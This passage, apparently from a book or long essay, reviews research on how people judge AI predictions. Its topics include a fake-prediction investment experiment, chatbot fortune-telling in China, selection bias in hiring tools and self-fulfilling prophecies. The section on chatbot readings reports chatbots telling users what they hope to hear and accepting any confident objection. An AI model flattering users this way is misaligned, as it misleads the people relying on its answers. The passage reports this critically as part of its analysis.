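People also care whether a task seems to call for judgement or calculation. In research reviewed by Mok and colleagues, people trusted algorithms less for detecting humour and planning weddings, and were more willing to take an algorithm's advice on how popular a song would be. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated art less favourably when it was labelled as AI work. But estimating whether someone will repay a loan is mostly calculation, and people still judged the model more harshly. They may also have seen refusing a loan as a question of fairness and wanted a person to be responsible for the decision.

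The source of a prediction may matter less when the prediction is about the reader, who can check a personality profile against their own memories. Someone judging a stranger's loan application has little to go on besides the details provided and the assessor's record. This explanation is plausible, but the Barnum and loan experiments don't test it because they also differed in their tasks, their labels and whether people saw mistakes.

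It also matters whether researchers measure ratings or results. A label can change how people rate a finished prediction, but not its accuracy. It could also change how well people perform with a tool, though the evidence for that is weak. This distinction matters when a company tests whether its AI helps people. Suppose users rate their own performance at 4.0 without the AI, 5.0 with a sham version, and 5.2 with the real one. Without the sham for comparison, the company might credit the AI with the whole 1.2-point gain, when the description accounts for 1.0 and the working system adds only 0.2. The system might still be worth having if users solve more problems with it than with the sham, but the company can find that out only by counting the problems they solve.

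## Do people believe AI predictions about themselves as they believe horoscopes?

People find a favourable prediction about themselves more accurate when they think it comes from AI than when they think it comes from astrology, but no more accurate than when they think it comes from a personality test. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested this by showing 238 people predictions about how they would invest money. The researchers wrote the predictions in advance, without using any information about the participants, and had ChatGPT vary the wording.

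### The investment game

Lee and colleagues recruited 300 people online and excluded 62 who gave incomplete answers or failed attention checks. Participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short test modelled on the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, and played an investment game. They started with $10,000 in virtual money and divided it among high-, medium- and low-risk investments in each of ten rounds, each representing a year. The researchers told participants that a good result would increase their pay, and that the predictions would draw on their answers and on how they had played.

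Everyone then read three predictions in random order, supposedly from astrology, the personality test and AI. A random half of the participants got favourable predictions from all three sources, telling them that they would invest rationally, had a good grasp of their emotions and would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive, let emotion sway them and would earn below-average returns. Apart from small variations in wording, the three predictions differed only in their openings. The astrology version began with the Moon approaching Saturn, the personality version with the reader's Myers-Briggs profile, and the AI version with "the digital echo of your actions".

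After each prediction, participants rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Quality | Statements |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | "I find the prediction convincing"; "The prediction is accurate" |
| Personal fit | "I can identify with the prediction"; "The prediction describes me very well" |
| Reliability of the source | "The source of the prediction is reliable"; "I trust the source of the prediction" |
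| Usefulness | "I find the prediction helpful"; "The prediction is useful for making future decisions" |

Lee and colleagues call the accuracy pair "perceived validity". It is closest to what other researchers measure as perceived accuracy, although people can find a prediction convincing without being sure it is accurate.

A favourable AI prediction scored an estimated 5.10 out of 7 for accuracy. This figure comes from a statistical model and applies to a reference participant, a woman with a bachelor's degree and average scores on the other traits measured, so it isn't the average of everyone's ratings. The same prediction scored 0.66 points lower when it came from astrology and 0.07 points higher when it came from the personality test, though the second difference is well within the range of chance.

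Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, and the drop was about the same for all three sources. Unfavourable AI predictions therefore scored about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale. People generally found only the favourable made-up predictions convincing, although Lee and colleagues write that this was true of the predictions overall.

Participants rated how well a description fit them separately from how reliable its source was. Favourable AI predictions scored 5.33 for fit and 4.19 for reliability, compared with 4.90 and 3.22 for astrology. AI's lead over astrology was more than twice as large on reliability (0.97) as on fit (0.43). Many participants evidently recognised themselves in a horoscope while doubting that horoscopes are reliable. Forer's students, by contrast, had rated the test and its result about equally.

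### Who believed the predictions

Lee and colleagues interpret their results as "rational superstition". They take the phrase from Alexander Wilson's philosophical paper on a nearly superstitious faith in technology's power to shape the future, and apply it to people who believe an AI prediction through intuition and mental shortcuts rather than by weighing the evidence. Their main support is that people with stronger paranormal beliefs rated AI predictions as more accurate, while more analytical thinkers did not rate them significantly differently than less analytical thinkers did.

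The model's coefficients give the change in accuracy rating for each point on a trait's scale. These changes look tiny because some of the scales are long, so the table converts them into the difference in rating between people one standard deviation apart on the trait, a fairly ordinary gap, and between the lowest and highest scorers in the sample.

| Trait | Change per point | Range of scores | Difference for one standard deviation | Difference across the whole range |
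|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paranormal belief | +0.02 | 15 to 95 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Positive attitude to AI | +0.04 | 4 to 40 | +0.3 | +1.4 |
| Interest in one's future investing | +0.27 | 1 to 5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.15 | 1 to 7 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Age in years | −0.02 | 19 to 75 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Analytic thinking (not significant) | +0.13 | −4.29 to 2.61 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

Someone with the strongest belief in the paranormal would rate a favourable AI prediction about 1.6 points higher than an otherwise similar person with the weakest belief, which is more than twice the gap between AI and astrology. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.4 points and few people are at either extreme.

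To measure analytic thinking, Lee and colleagues combined a liking for mental effort with scores on trick questions, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place (second, not first). They had expected analytic thinkers to favour AI over astrology and personality tests. The result was in that direction but not statistically significant. Across the whole range of scores, it is compatible with anything from practically no difference to analytic thinkers rating AI predictions about 1.8 points higher. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that analytic thinkers were much more sceptical about the AI prediction's accuracy, though it does not show that analytic thinking is irrelevant. People who said they knew more about AI, astrology and personality psychology weren't noticeably more sceptical either.

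### How biases and mental models might reinforce each other

Lee and colleagues propose that a poor understanding of AI and ordinary cognitive biases strengthen each other, roughly as follows.

1. Stories about all-knowing machines leave people with an incomplete mental model, in which AI can see things about them that it can't.
2. Because they expect insight, they take a general description as a personal one. This is the Barnum effect.
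3. If the description also matches how they see themselves, they don't ask whether the evidence supports it.
4. The apparent success confirms their belief that AI can see into people, and they accept the next prediction more easily.

The third step is an example of belief bias, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. The argument "Good investors stay calm. Sam stays calm. Therefore Sam is a good investor" is invalid, because plenty of calm people invest badly, but someone who already admires Sam's investments may not notice. Lee and colleagues cite a theory that people apply logic mainly to conclusions they find hard to believe. A participant who thinks he is sensible with money would then have little reason to wonder how his clicks could reveal that.

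Each step is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure any of them. To measure the Barnum effect, the researchers would have had to ask how well the same prediction described other people. To detect belief bias, they would have had to vary the evidence and the conclusion separately, for example by basing some predictions on ten rounds of play and others on a single click. If people ignored that difference only when they liked the conclusion, belief bias would be a good explanation. To study mental models, they would have had to ask what participants thought the AI did. Their attitude questions instead covered whether AI would improve participants' lives and work and benefit humanity, and a person can be hopeful about AI without knowing how it makes predictions. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it couldn't detect a loop that builds up over repeated use.

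### Simpler explanations

Lee and colleagues found that people who rated the astrology and personality predictions highly also tended to rate the AI prediction highly. With the other ratings and traits held constant, the AI rating was 0.31 points higher for each additional point in the astrology rating and 0.46 points higher for each additional point in the personality rating. They see this as a sign that people approach AI much as they approach astrology.

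But the three predictions shared their core sentences. Someone who considers herself level-headed about money would agree with that description all three times, whatever she thinks of astrology. Someone else may use the high end of every rating scale. Either tendency would produce the correlation without any superstition. A better test would use contradictory predictions, such as an AI prediction that describes a participant as cautious and a horoscope that describes her as reckless. If people who believed the horoscope still tended to believe the AI, the correlation could not come from agreeing with the same description.

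Shared sentences can't explain the link between paranormal belief and belief in the predictions, because the paranormal scale covers subjects such as ghosts, not investing. A habit of agreeing with statements might explain it, since agreement raises the score on all 15 statements of the paranormal scale, the four statements about AI and the eight ratings of each prediction. But people who described themselves as more gullible did not rate the predictions higher, which is evidence against a general habit of agreeing. Participants may have been reluctant to call themselves gullible, though, just after saying how convincing they found the predictions.

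"Superstition" is also a loose label for what the scale measures, because four of its statements concern God, the devil, heaven and hell, and life after death. A devout person who agreed completely with those four and rejected every statement about horoscopes, psychics and black cats would still score 24 points above the minimum. The link was also not specific to AI, since paranormal belief raised ratings of the personality-test prediction about as much as it raised ratings of the AI prediction.

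Another reason for doubt is that participants answered the questions about their attitude to AI and their interest in investing after reading the predictions. Someone who has just heard from an "AI" that she is a rational investor with good returns ahead may well feel warmer towards AI as a result.

No participant received a genuine prediction, although the researchers could have based one on the ten rounds of investment decisions. We therefore don't know whether, or by how much, people would have rated a genuine prediction higher than the made-up one. The researchers also didn't check whether the made-up predictions were wrong, and some participants who read that they invested rationally presumably do.

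The evidence is stronger for the effects of the source and of good or bad news, because the researchers controlled both. People can find a prediction fairly accurate even when it uses nothing they have supplied, and they find it more accurate when it is favourable. They also believed the AI version more than the horoscope, though its different opening may have contributed. This was reasonable given what they had been told, because they thought the AI's prediction was based on ten rounds of their own investments, which are far better evidence of how someone invests than the positions of the planets.

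### Good news and perceived accuracy

Lee's master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, has a separate chapter on favourable and unfavourable predictions. The chapter reanalyses the same 238 people's ratings with a slightly different model, so it is not a second experiment that confirms the first. Lee had registered the question in advance as a secondary hypothesis. The averages below combine all three sources.

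| Rating | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fit | 5.18 | 3.70 | 1.48 |
| Accuracy | 4.89 | 3.70 | 1.19 |
| Reliability of the source | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.73 |

The difference in rated accuracy is large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* reports that favourable predictions were rated 36% higher for accuracy and 42% higher for personal fit. Percentages are a poor way to compare ratings that start at 1, because they depend on how the scale is numbered. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the 36% would become 48%.

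Lee attributes the difference to a general preference for good news, but participants may also have been judging the predictions correctly. They had just played ten rounds of an investment game, and those who had played cautiously had good reason to reject a prediction that called them impulsive. Ratings of the unfavourable predictions varied more from person to person, which would make sense if only some participants recognised themselves in them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using the record of the game to give some people accurate bad news and others inaccurate good news.

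The second analysis also clarifies the odd result for gullibility. Among people who received favourable predictions, those who called themselves more gullible gave lower accuracy ratings, but there was almost no such relationship among people who received unfavourable ones. Lee suggests that people who have just endorsed a flattering prediction may be reluctant to admit they are easily fooled.

### Fortune-telling with chatbots

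Outside the laboratory, many people now use AI as a fortune-teller. Three 2026 studies examined this practice in China. One is Ling and colleagues' study of interviews and online posts. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments about fortune-telling with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,045 posts and interviewed 20 users. All three drew on the social media platform RedNote (Xiaohongshu), so some posts may appear in more than one study.

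The posts mostly concern practical uncertainties. In Lin and colleagues' sample, 27% were about romance, 23% about careers and 11% about studies, and a few asked for help finding lost property. Users commonly ask the chatbot to act as a master of Bazi, a Chinese system that reads a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth. Newer chatbots may calculate a Bazi chart more reliably, but even a correct chart contains no information about whether an employer will make an offer.

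The studies give different impressions of how many people believe the readings. Li and colleagues used a language model to sort the posts and comments, and classed 43% as expressing belief, 18% as expressing disbelief and the rest as neutral or unclear. Of those that took a position, 71% expressed belief. Lin and colleagues sorted their posts by hand and classed 61% as positive about AI fortune-telling, but only 28% as expressing trust in it, with 36% sceptical and 6% openly distrustful. Of the posts that took a position on credibility, 40% expressed trust.

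Part of the gap probably comes from comparing comments with posts, and part from how the researchers defined belief. When a chatbot told one user that true love would arrive this year, the user asked it to calculate the man's phone number as well. A post like that is positive about the prediction without expressing belief in it. Some people also use readings for comfort while doubting them. A student preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam told Li and colleagues that the readings made her less anxious, but added, "I don't really believe in it."

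Lin and colleagues also had participants consult a chatbot during the interview. Seventeen of them rated their confidence in some future outcome, such as losing weight, before and after the reading. Their ratings changed by about ten points out of 100 on average, and five people's ratings didn't change. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the ratings would have changed if people had just answered twice.

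### Believing the chatbot or believing Bazi

People who ask a chatbot to tell their fortune may be relying on an older belief, so the practice is not clear evidence of superstition about AI. Li and colleagues point to prompts that tell the chatbot to follow Bazi theory strictly, and argue that faith in Bazi makes the answer plausible. A common complaint is that the chatbot has drawn up the birth chart incorrectly. People who make this complaint doubt the chatbot's competence at Bazi without questioning Bazi itself.

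Some believers in divination trust AI less because of their beliefs. One user told Li and colleagues that reading someone's fate requires sensing their energy, which AI "definitely can't" do. Professional diviners said much the same, though they have a commercial reason to. For people like these, stronger paranormal beliefs would make an AI reading seem less accurate, the opposite of what the investment experiment found. But the experiment's participants were judging whether AI could predict their investing from data, while the diviners were judging whether it could practise a spiritual art.

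Other users combine the two sources of authority. They tag their posts with both DeepSeek and "algorithm", or describe fortune-telling as a set of formulas, all of which a computer could eventually learn. Another popular tag is a phrase meaning that science ends in mysticism. Someone who switches between these views can credit a successful reading to big data or take it as proof of something beyond data. One commenter took the second view after a DeepSeek reading correctly mentioned a change of school in fourth grade.

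### What users call accurate

Many users call a reading accurate because it matches what they already know about themselves. A commenter quoted by Li and colleagues was impressed that DeepSeek had suggested finance and social media as career paths, because she was studying financial management and ran new media for her student council. The reading described her present more than it predicted her future. Finance is also a common suggestion for a young person in China, and nobody had recorded how often DeepSeek makes it.

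Some people supply the detail that makes a vague reading fit. One person Lin and colleagues interviewed read "pay attention to your kidneys" as advice to go to bed earlier. A user who had lost a ring was told that it was near a source of water and found it in the kitchen sink. The hint may have helped, since a sink is a sensible place to look for a ring, but it would have seemed just as accurate if the ring had turned up in the bathroom or beside the washing machine.

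Some predictions are even less likely to fail. A woman told Li and colleagues that her boyfriend, who drives abroad, regularly asks DeepSeek to interpret tarot cards to find out whether he will get a traffic ticket. Sometimes it answers that he is fine, and sometimes that the police noticed him but couldn't be bothered. Both answers predict that no ticket will arrive, which is true for most drivers on most days, and he can't find out whether any police officer saw him. Only the answer that a ticket is definitely coming would probably be wrong if the readings were guesses. The couple considered the readings "incredibly accurate", but to check this they would need to count how often that answer was followed by a ticket.

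Predictions sometimes fail clearly when they include a date or a number. One user was still waiting for a job offer the day after DeepSeek's deadline, and another scored 566 in an exam after a prediction of 638. Predictions this specific could have been good evidence for the method because they are hard to guess correctly. But even an exact hit is weak evidence if thousands of people ask. If 10,000 users each receive a prediction with a one-in-100 chance of coming true by luck, about 100 of them will have a correct prediction to report.

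Users also treat agreement between readings as a sign of accuracy. One reasoned that her reading was probably right because DeepSeek, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao gave roughly the same account of her luck. But the chatbots may have learned from many of the same texts about Bazi, in which case their agreement adds little evidence of accuracy. Disagreement is more useful, because when a user enters the same birth details twice and gets opposite answers, at least one must be wrong. Several commenters sensibly lost faith for this reason.

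### Asking until a reading fits

Some people repeat a question to test the chatbot, looking for a reason to doubt it, while others repeat it to get an answer they like. One woman told Ling and colleagues that she recalculates when she feels "a slight deviation", and another asks the same question until the answer feels right. If each reading independently has a 30% chance of satisfying a user, the chance that at least one of five will is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If she stops at the first one she likes and remembers only that one, the chatbot will seem to have understood her, even though each reading had only a 30% chance of satisfying her.

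Rewording the question can help even more, because each new version may tell the chatbot something about the user. A person who asks about her career, rejects the answer and adds that she is unhappy with her manager has given the chatbot material for a more fitting reply. Li and colleagues found that in most topics, 10% to 25% of the comments they studied asked for or shared prompts. In a discussion about lottery predictions, one user advised another to tell DeepSeek what they wanted and keep correcting it. That approach makes sense for editing a letter, but with a prediction it replaces the method's guess with the user's own hopes.

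Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. One user pasted a reading from DeepSeek into Gemini, which rejected it. The user then gave Gemini's objections to DeepSeek, which accepted them, and concluded that Gemini had the broader knowledge. But DeepSeek might have accepted any confident objection. The user could have checked by starting with a reading from Gemini and asking DeepSeek to criticise it.

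Seventeen participants in the study by Lin and colleagues noticed that the chatbot adapted its answers to their tone and expectations, for instance by following every setback with a happy ending. Two of them welcomed this because it gave them hope, while two others wanted a neutral tone, which they said would make the results more credible. One interviewee in the study by Ling and colleagues was unmoved because the AI always told her to stay hopeful. Favourable predictions seemed more accurate to participants in the investment experiment, but they read only one set of predictions, so they could not discover that the news was always good.

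### Why success stories crowd the feed

Social media shows only a selection of AI fortune-telling results. Li and colleagues argue that people have more reason to post about a startling success than about a dull or mistaken reading, and that people with no interest in fortune-telling rarely join the discussion. Lin and colleagues add that recommendation systems can make emotional stories and predictions that happened to come true more visible.

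Selective posting could make a chatbot's predictions look much more accurate than they are. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they will get a job offer this month, and it is right for 300 of them. If 20% of those 300 people post about it, but only 4% of the 700 who got a wrong answer do, there will be 60 success stories and 28 failures. Someone reading these posts would see a success rate of 68%, when the real one is 30%. If the platform shows each success story to twice as many people as each failure, successes will make up 81% of what readers see.

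People are five times as likely to post a success as a failure, so by Bayes's rule, the real odds of success, 300/700 or 0.43, become 2.14 among posts. The same rule applies to expressions of belief. If believers were five times as likely to comment as disbelievers, the 71% in Li and colleagues' sample would correspond to only about a third of users with an opinion.

Nobody has measured the real ratio, and some posts are biased against AI. Human fortune-tellers post under the same topics to win customers, and Li and colleagues found a recurring script in which someone complains that DeepSeek got everything wrong, then praises an unnamed master whose predictions all came true.

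## Why does experience with a system often fail to correct a wrong impression?

Using a system for months corrects a wrong impression of its accuracy only if the user sees its mistakes and counts them as mistakes. People often explain mistakes away or make up their minds after the first few results. They may never learn what happened to the cases the system rejected. When they have no results to check against, they tend to judge the system by whether it agrees with them.

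### Testing a meter that moved at random

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A gauge moved as they typed, and a caption said that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was. In fact the gauge moved up or down at random whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight bias in one direction, so over a whole text it drifted towards positive or negative. Because it didn't react to short words like "of" and "the", it seemed to skip uninformative words.

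The median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people rated the meter accurate as inaccurate. Many of them had tested it, but both a rise after positive words and the lack of one could count in its favour. One person typed "father" and "trust", saw the meter rise both times, and concluded that it recognised pleasant words. Another added a couple of positive words to the end of a gloomy paragraph, saw little reaction, and was also impressed.

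Users also made excuses for the meter's errors. "I did not give it enough to work with," one wrote. Another called it "somewhat inaccurate" because one of the three events had been negative, then decided in the same comment that it was "rather accurate" because the other two had been positive. A third thought the text alone should have received a more neutral score, but added that the week had been emotionally difficult. Springer and colleagues took such comments as a sign that some people believed the meter could detect how they really felt, beyond what they had written.

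In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) defines the term to cover both how people seek evidence and how they interpret it. With the mood meter, interpretation was probably the bigger problem. Typing "father" is a reasonable test, because the meter could have failed it. Suppose a working meter rises after a pleasant word 90% of the time and a random one 50% of the time. Each rise then multiplies the odds that the meter works by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each failure to rise multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. After two rises and one failure, the odds should be about 0.65 times their starting value, so the user should be slightly more doubtful. A user who excuses the failure will instead multiply the odds by 3.24.

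Twelve people can't establish how common this is. The standard error of a percentage from a sample of 12 can be as large as 14 points, so if half of them believed in the meter, the true share could be from about 22% to 78%. Four of the 12 were contacts of the researchers, and the researchers changed the meter after each of these four had tried it. The other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Nobody rated a working meter for comparison. Some users may also have been right about their reading, because if the direction of the drift was random, the meter would have ended on the correct side for about half of the people whose writing was clearly positive or clearly negative.

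The users' comments are better evidence than the median rating because they show how people can test a random device and still believe it works. *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems* summarises a second experiment, which compared versions of a mood meter with and without a display of how each word affected the score. Because this meter really did predict mood, the experiment can't show how many people a random meter would convince.

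### The applicants nobody hired

Even someone who counts every miss may see only some of the outcomes. In 1978, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published a mathematical model of how people can become confident in poor judgement through experience. In *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), they explain that the difficulty arises when a judgement determines who gets a chance. For example, an employer hires the applicants who seem promising and never finds out how the others would have done.

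Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 80 of them would succeed if hired. A hiring tool picks 20 applicants at random. On average, the result looks like this:

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hired (20) | 16 | 4 |
| Rejected (80) | 64 | 16 |

The employer sees only the first row, in which the tool appears to have been right 16 times out of 20. If each rejection counts as a prediction of failure, the tool misjudged 64 of the 80 people it rejected. Overall, it judged 32 of the 100 applicants correctly.

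The 80% success rate comes from the base rate. A perfect tool would have produced 20 successful hires, only four more than the random one. If the job were harder and only 20 of the 100 applicants could do it, a random tool would produce about four successes in 20, and the employer would soon become suspicious. A useful tool that doubled this to eight would still seem to fail more often than not. An employer who compared visible results would therefore prefer the random tool used for the easier job to this one.

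The success rate an employer sees also depends on the share of applicants hired. If a tool has some validity, an employer who hires only the few highest scorers will usually see a better success rate than one who uses the same tool but hires the top half.

Supporting the applicants a tool selects can make the tool look even better. Suppose everyone hired gets training and a mentor, and this prevents half of the failures, two out of four. The visible success rate rises from 80% to 90%. The employer may credit the tool, but with the same support, 72 of the 80 rejected applicants would have succeeded, which is also 90%.

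Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. If good service brings good tips, his predictions will seem to come true whichever customers he picks. He could check by giving some of the promising customers poor service and some of the unpromising ones good service. But if he really can spot good tippers, the experiment will cost him money.

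An employer faces the same choice. It could test its selection tool by hiring 20 rejected applicants at random and giving them the same training. If the tool is useless, about 18 of them would succeed, the same proportion as among the applicants the tool chose. If the tool works, the employer will have paid for some bad hires to find that out. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people who understood this dilemma would necessarily choose to learn.

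Memory makes the missing cases even easier to overlook. According to Einhorn and Hogarth, William Estes found in 1970s experiments with simulated opinion polls that people stored outcomes as counts, not as probabilities. To turn a count into a rate, a person also has to keep track of the times the event didn't happen. A recruiter may remember five excellent people the tool recommended but not how many it recommended in total. The recruiter also has no memories of how the rejected applicants turned out, just as users of a dating app never date the people it filtered out.

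### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Sometimes people never learn whether a system's predictions were right, or learn only years later. They can still compare the predictions with their own opinions.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people do this. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. For each case, the workers read facts such as the two people's ages and how attractive one had found the other. They made a prediction, saw a model's, and gave a final answer. Nobody told them which answers were right.

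People in an earlier study had felt confident about the first 20 cases, although the majority had been wrong about six of them. Each worker saw predictions from one of three models. All three models were right in 14 of the 20 cases, but one agreed with the majority in 8 cases, another in 14 and the third in all 20. In the next ten cases, people tended to be unsure and all three models gave identical predictions.

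In those last ten cases, workers whose model had agreed with them most were more likely to switch to its answer than workers whose model had agreed with them least. The difference was about half a standard deviation. The high-agreement group also thought their model was more accurate, more reliable and easier to understand, and they followed it more even when it was wrong.

Workers relied most on the model that always matched the majority, even though it made the same six mistakes as the majority and so could not have corrected any of them. The model that matched the majority least often was right in all six of those cases, but wrong in six others where the majority was right.

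Judging a system by agreement is still sensible in some circumstances. Suppose a user is right in a fraction *p* of yes-or-no cases and a model is right in a fraction *m*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*).

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate model in 82% of cases, but with a 60% accurate model in only 58%. For this user, agreement is a good guide to which model is better, but it is less informative for less accurate users. Someone who is right only half the time will agree with any such model in half of all cases, however accurate it is.

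The rule also fails when people are less accurate than they think. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time but feels certain of every answer. A model that is right 90% of the time will agree with this user 66% of the time. The user will blame the model for every disagreement and conclude that it is right only 66% of the time.

People can also overrate a model because it shares their mistakes. If a user who is right 70% of the time judges models by how often they agree with him, a model that makes exactly the same mistakes will seem perfect, and he will prefer it to one that is right 90% of the time. This could easily happen in hiring. If a company trains a model on its managers' past decisions, the managers will probably agree with its predictions, because it has learned their preferences and any prejudices. People who judge a personality profile by how well it matches their view of themselves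 run a similar risk, since a profile that only repeats their questionnaire answers will match very well.

Telling people how accurate a model is can largely stop them from judging it by how often it agrees with them. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 other workers, after the first 20 cases, that their model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. The workers followed the 80% model more, and how often a model had agreed with them earlier no longer significantly affected whether they followed it. Among workers told 80%, those whose model had agreed with them more still considered it more competent and reliable, but they did not follow it more.

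How much people rely on a model also depends on how sure they were of their own judgments when it agreed or disagreed with them. In a third experiment, with 402 workers, Lu and Yin varied this while keeping the intended amount of agreement the same. Workers who had agreed with the model mainly on cases they felt sure about relied on it less if it had also contradicted them on such cases than if it had contradicted them only on uncertain ones. Among workers who had agreed with it mainly on uncertain cases, it made no significant difference which kind of case they had disagreed on. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure of their own judgment at a task may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know. They had to leave out about a quarter of the workers to make the groups comparable, so this result is less secure than the other two.

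### First impressions

If a system's accuracy is stable, two people who see the same right and wrong answers in a different order have the same evidence and should reach the same conclusion.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name that supposedly came from an image-recognition system. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correctly named photographs first, and the others saw all the wrongly named ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

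Among the people with training, those who saw the mistakes first trusted the system less on average and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. Early trust was easier to revise than early distrust. Of the 28 who saw the correct names first, 21 said their trust had fallen as the mistakes appeared. Of the 27 who saw the mistakes first, only eight said their trust had risen and five said it had fallen, even though the last 19 names were all correct. One had noticed the improvement but found the earlier errors "too scandalous" to forgive.

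The system was wrong more often than it was right, so low trust in it was fair. But trained people who had seen the same 40 answers judged it differently, which is evidence of bias.

The order made no significant difference for the untrained participants, who overestimated the system's accuracy either way. They probably couldn't recognise a wrong name, so they learned little about how often the system was right from seeing forty predictions.

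A good first impression can also make people careless. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 110 students used a real AI tool to search cooking videos and check whether kitchen staff had followed certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it often missed or misidentified. Students who began with the tool's strengths made more mistakes in checking the rules, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to relying on it too much. Students who began with its weaknesses made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Both effects were modest, with the order of the rules accounting for roughly 6% of the variation between students in each case. Showing some students how the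 tool had reached its answers did not remove either effect.

Newer evidence suggests that first impressions often matter less than this. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box showing where an AI had supposedly found a face, though no AI was involved. They could either confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the box was in the right place for 24 of the 40 photographs. Accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

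Afterwards, the three groups gave almost identical ratings of accuracy and trust, all between 3.0 and 3.2 out of 7. The only clear effect of order was on difficult photographs with a misplaced box. In these photographs, the boxes of people who had seen most of the mistakes early overlapped the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

In the second experiment, participants first worked with a model that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. They were then told that the developers had updated it, and everyone used a model that was right 60% of the time. Their earlier experience had no significant effect on how often they agreed with the new version or how they rated it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update.

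Order mattered much more to the entomologists than to the people looking for faces. The ability to spot errors doesn't explain this alone, because both groups could spot many of them. A likelier reason is that the entomologists had a more extreme experience. Those who saw the mistakes first saw 21 in a row, whereas the models shown to people looking for faces were never wrong more than 60% of the time over half a session. A start may have to be terrible, not just mediocre, to leave a lasting impression. This is an inference from two experiments that also differed in other ways, and neither used a chatbot.

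In everyday life, a bad first impression can also last because people stop using the system. Someone who trusts a system too much keeps using it and may be corrected by its mistakes, but someone who gives up after a bad first week sees no further evidence. In Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment, for example, parents were less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot Dewey after seeing a less human-like mistake, and those who didn't ask couldn't learn by using it that most of its answers were helpful. Because AI is improving quickly, people who gave up on an early chatbot may be more wrong about chatbots now than when they stopped. An announced update might lead them to reconsider, as it seems to have done in the experiment with faces, but only if they hear about it and try again.

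### When people do learn

People can best learn how accurate a system is when feedback is frequent, prompt and complete. A weather app's rain forecasts meet all three conditions. A new forecast arrives every day, the outcome follows within hours, and users find out whether it rained even if they ignored the forecast.

Feedback has to be frequent because a few results are weak evidence of how accurate a tool is. A tool that is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine of its first ten predictions right, which would make it look like one that is right 90% of the time. Its chance of getting at least 45 of the first 50 right is less than one in 1,000. Someone who checks the weather every day sees 50 outcomes in under two months. A manager who hires ten people a year and needs a year to judge each of them will wait about six years, and the company may well have replaced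 the hiring tool by then. Delay also gives other causes, such as training or a change of boss, more time to affect the result.

The workers in the assembly-line game had frequent, prompt feedback, and many learned when to override Marvin. But incomplete feedback can slow learning even when it is frequent and prompt. In Dreyfuss and Raux's practice rounds, participants saw only whether the option they chose had succeeded, not how the other would have done. Someone who always chose the AI could see that it was doing well without discovering that a human would have done better on the easy problems.

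Even good feedback has no effect on people who don't apply it to their next prediction. Kahneman and his fellow army assessors accepted that their method generally produced poor results, but remained just as confident in each forecast.

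## Can a prediction change the behaviour it predicts?

Feedback can also mislead people when a prediction has helped to cause the outcome. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. He gives the example of a student who is convinced he will fail an exam, spends more time worrying than studying, and fails. The student's fear was unfounded at first, but the result seems to confirm it.

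Merton's main illustration is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses because no bank can repay everybody at once. Anyone who spread the rumour can claim to have been right, although the bank would otherwise have survived for years. Merton noted that this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit.

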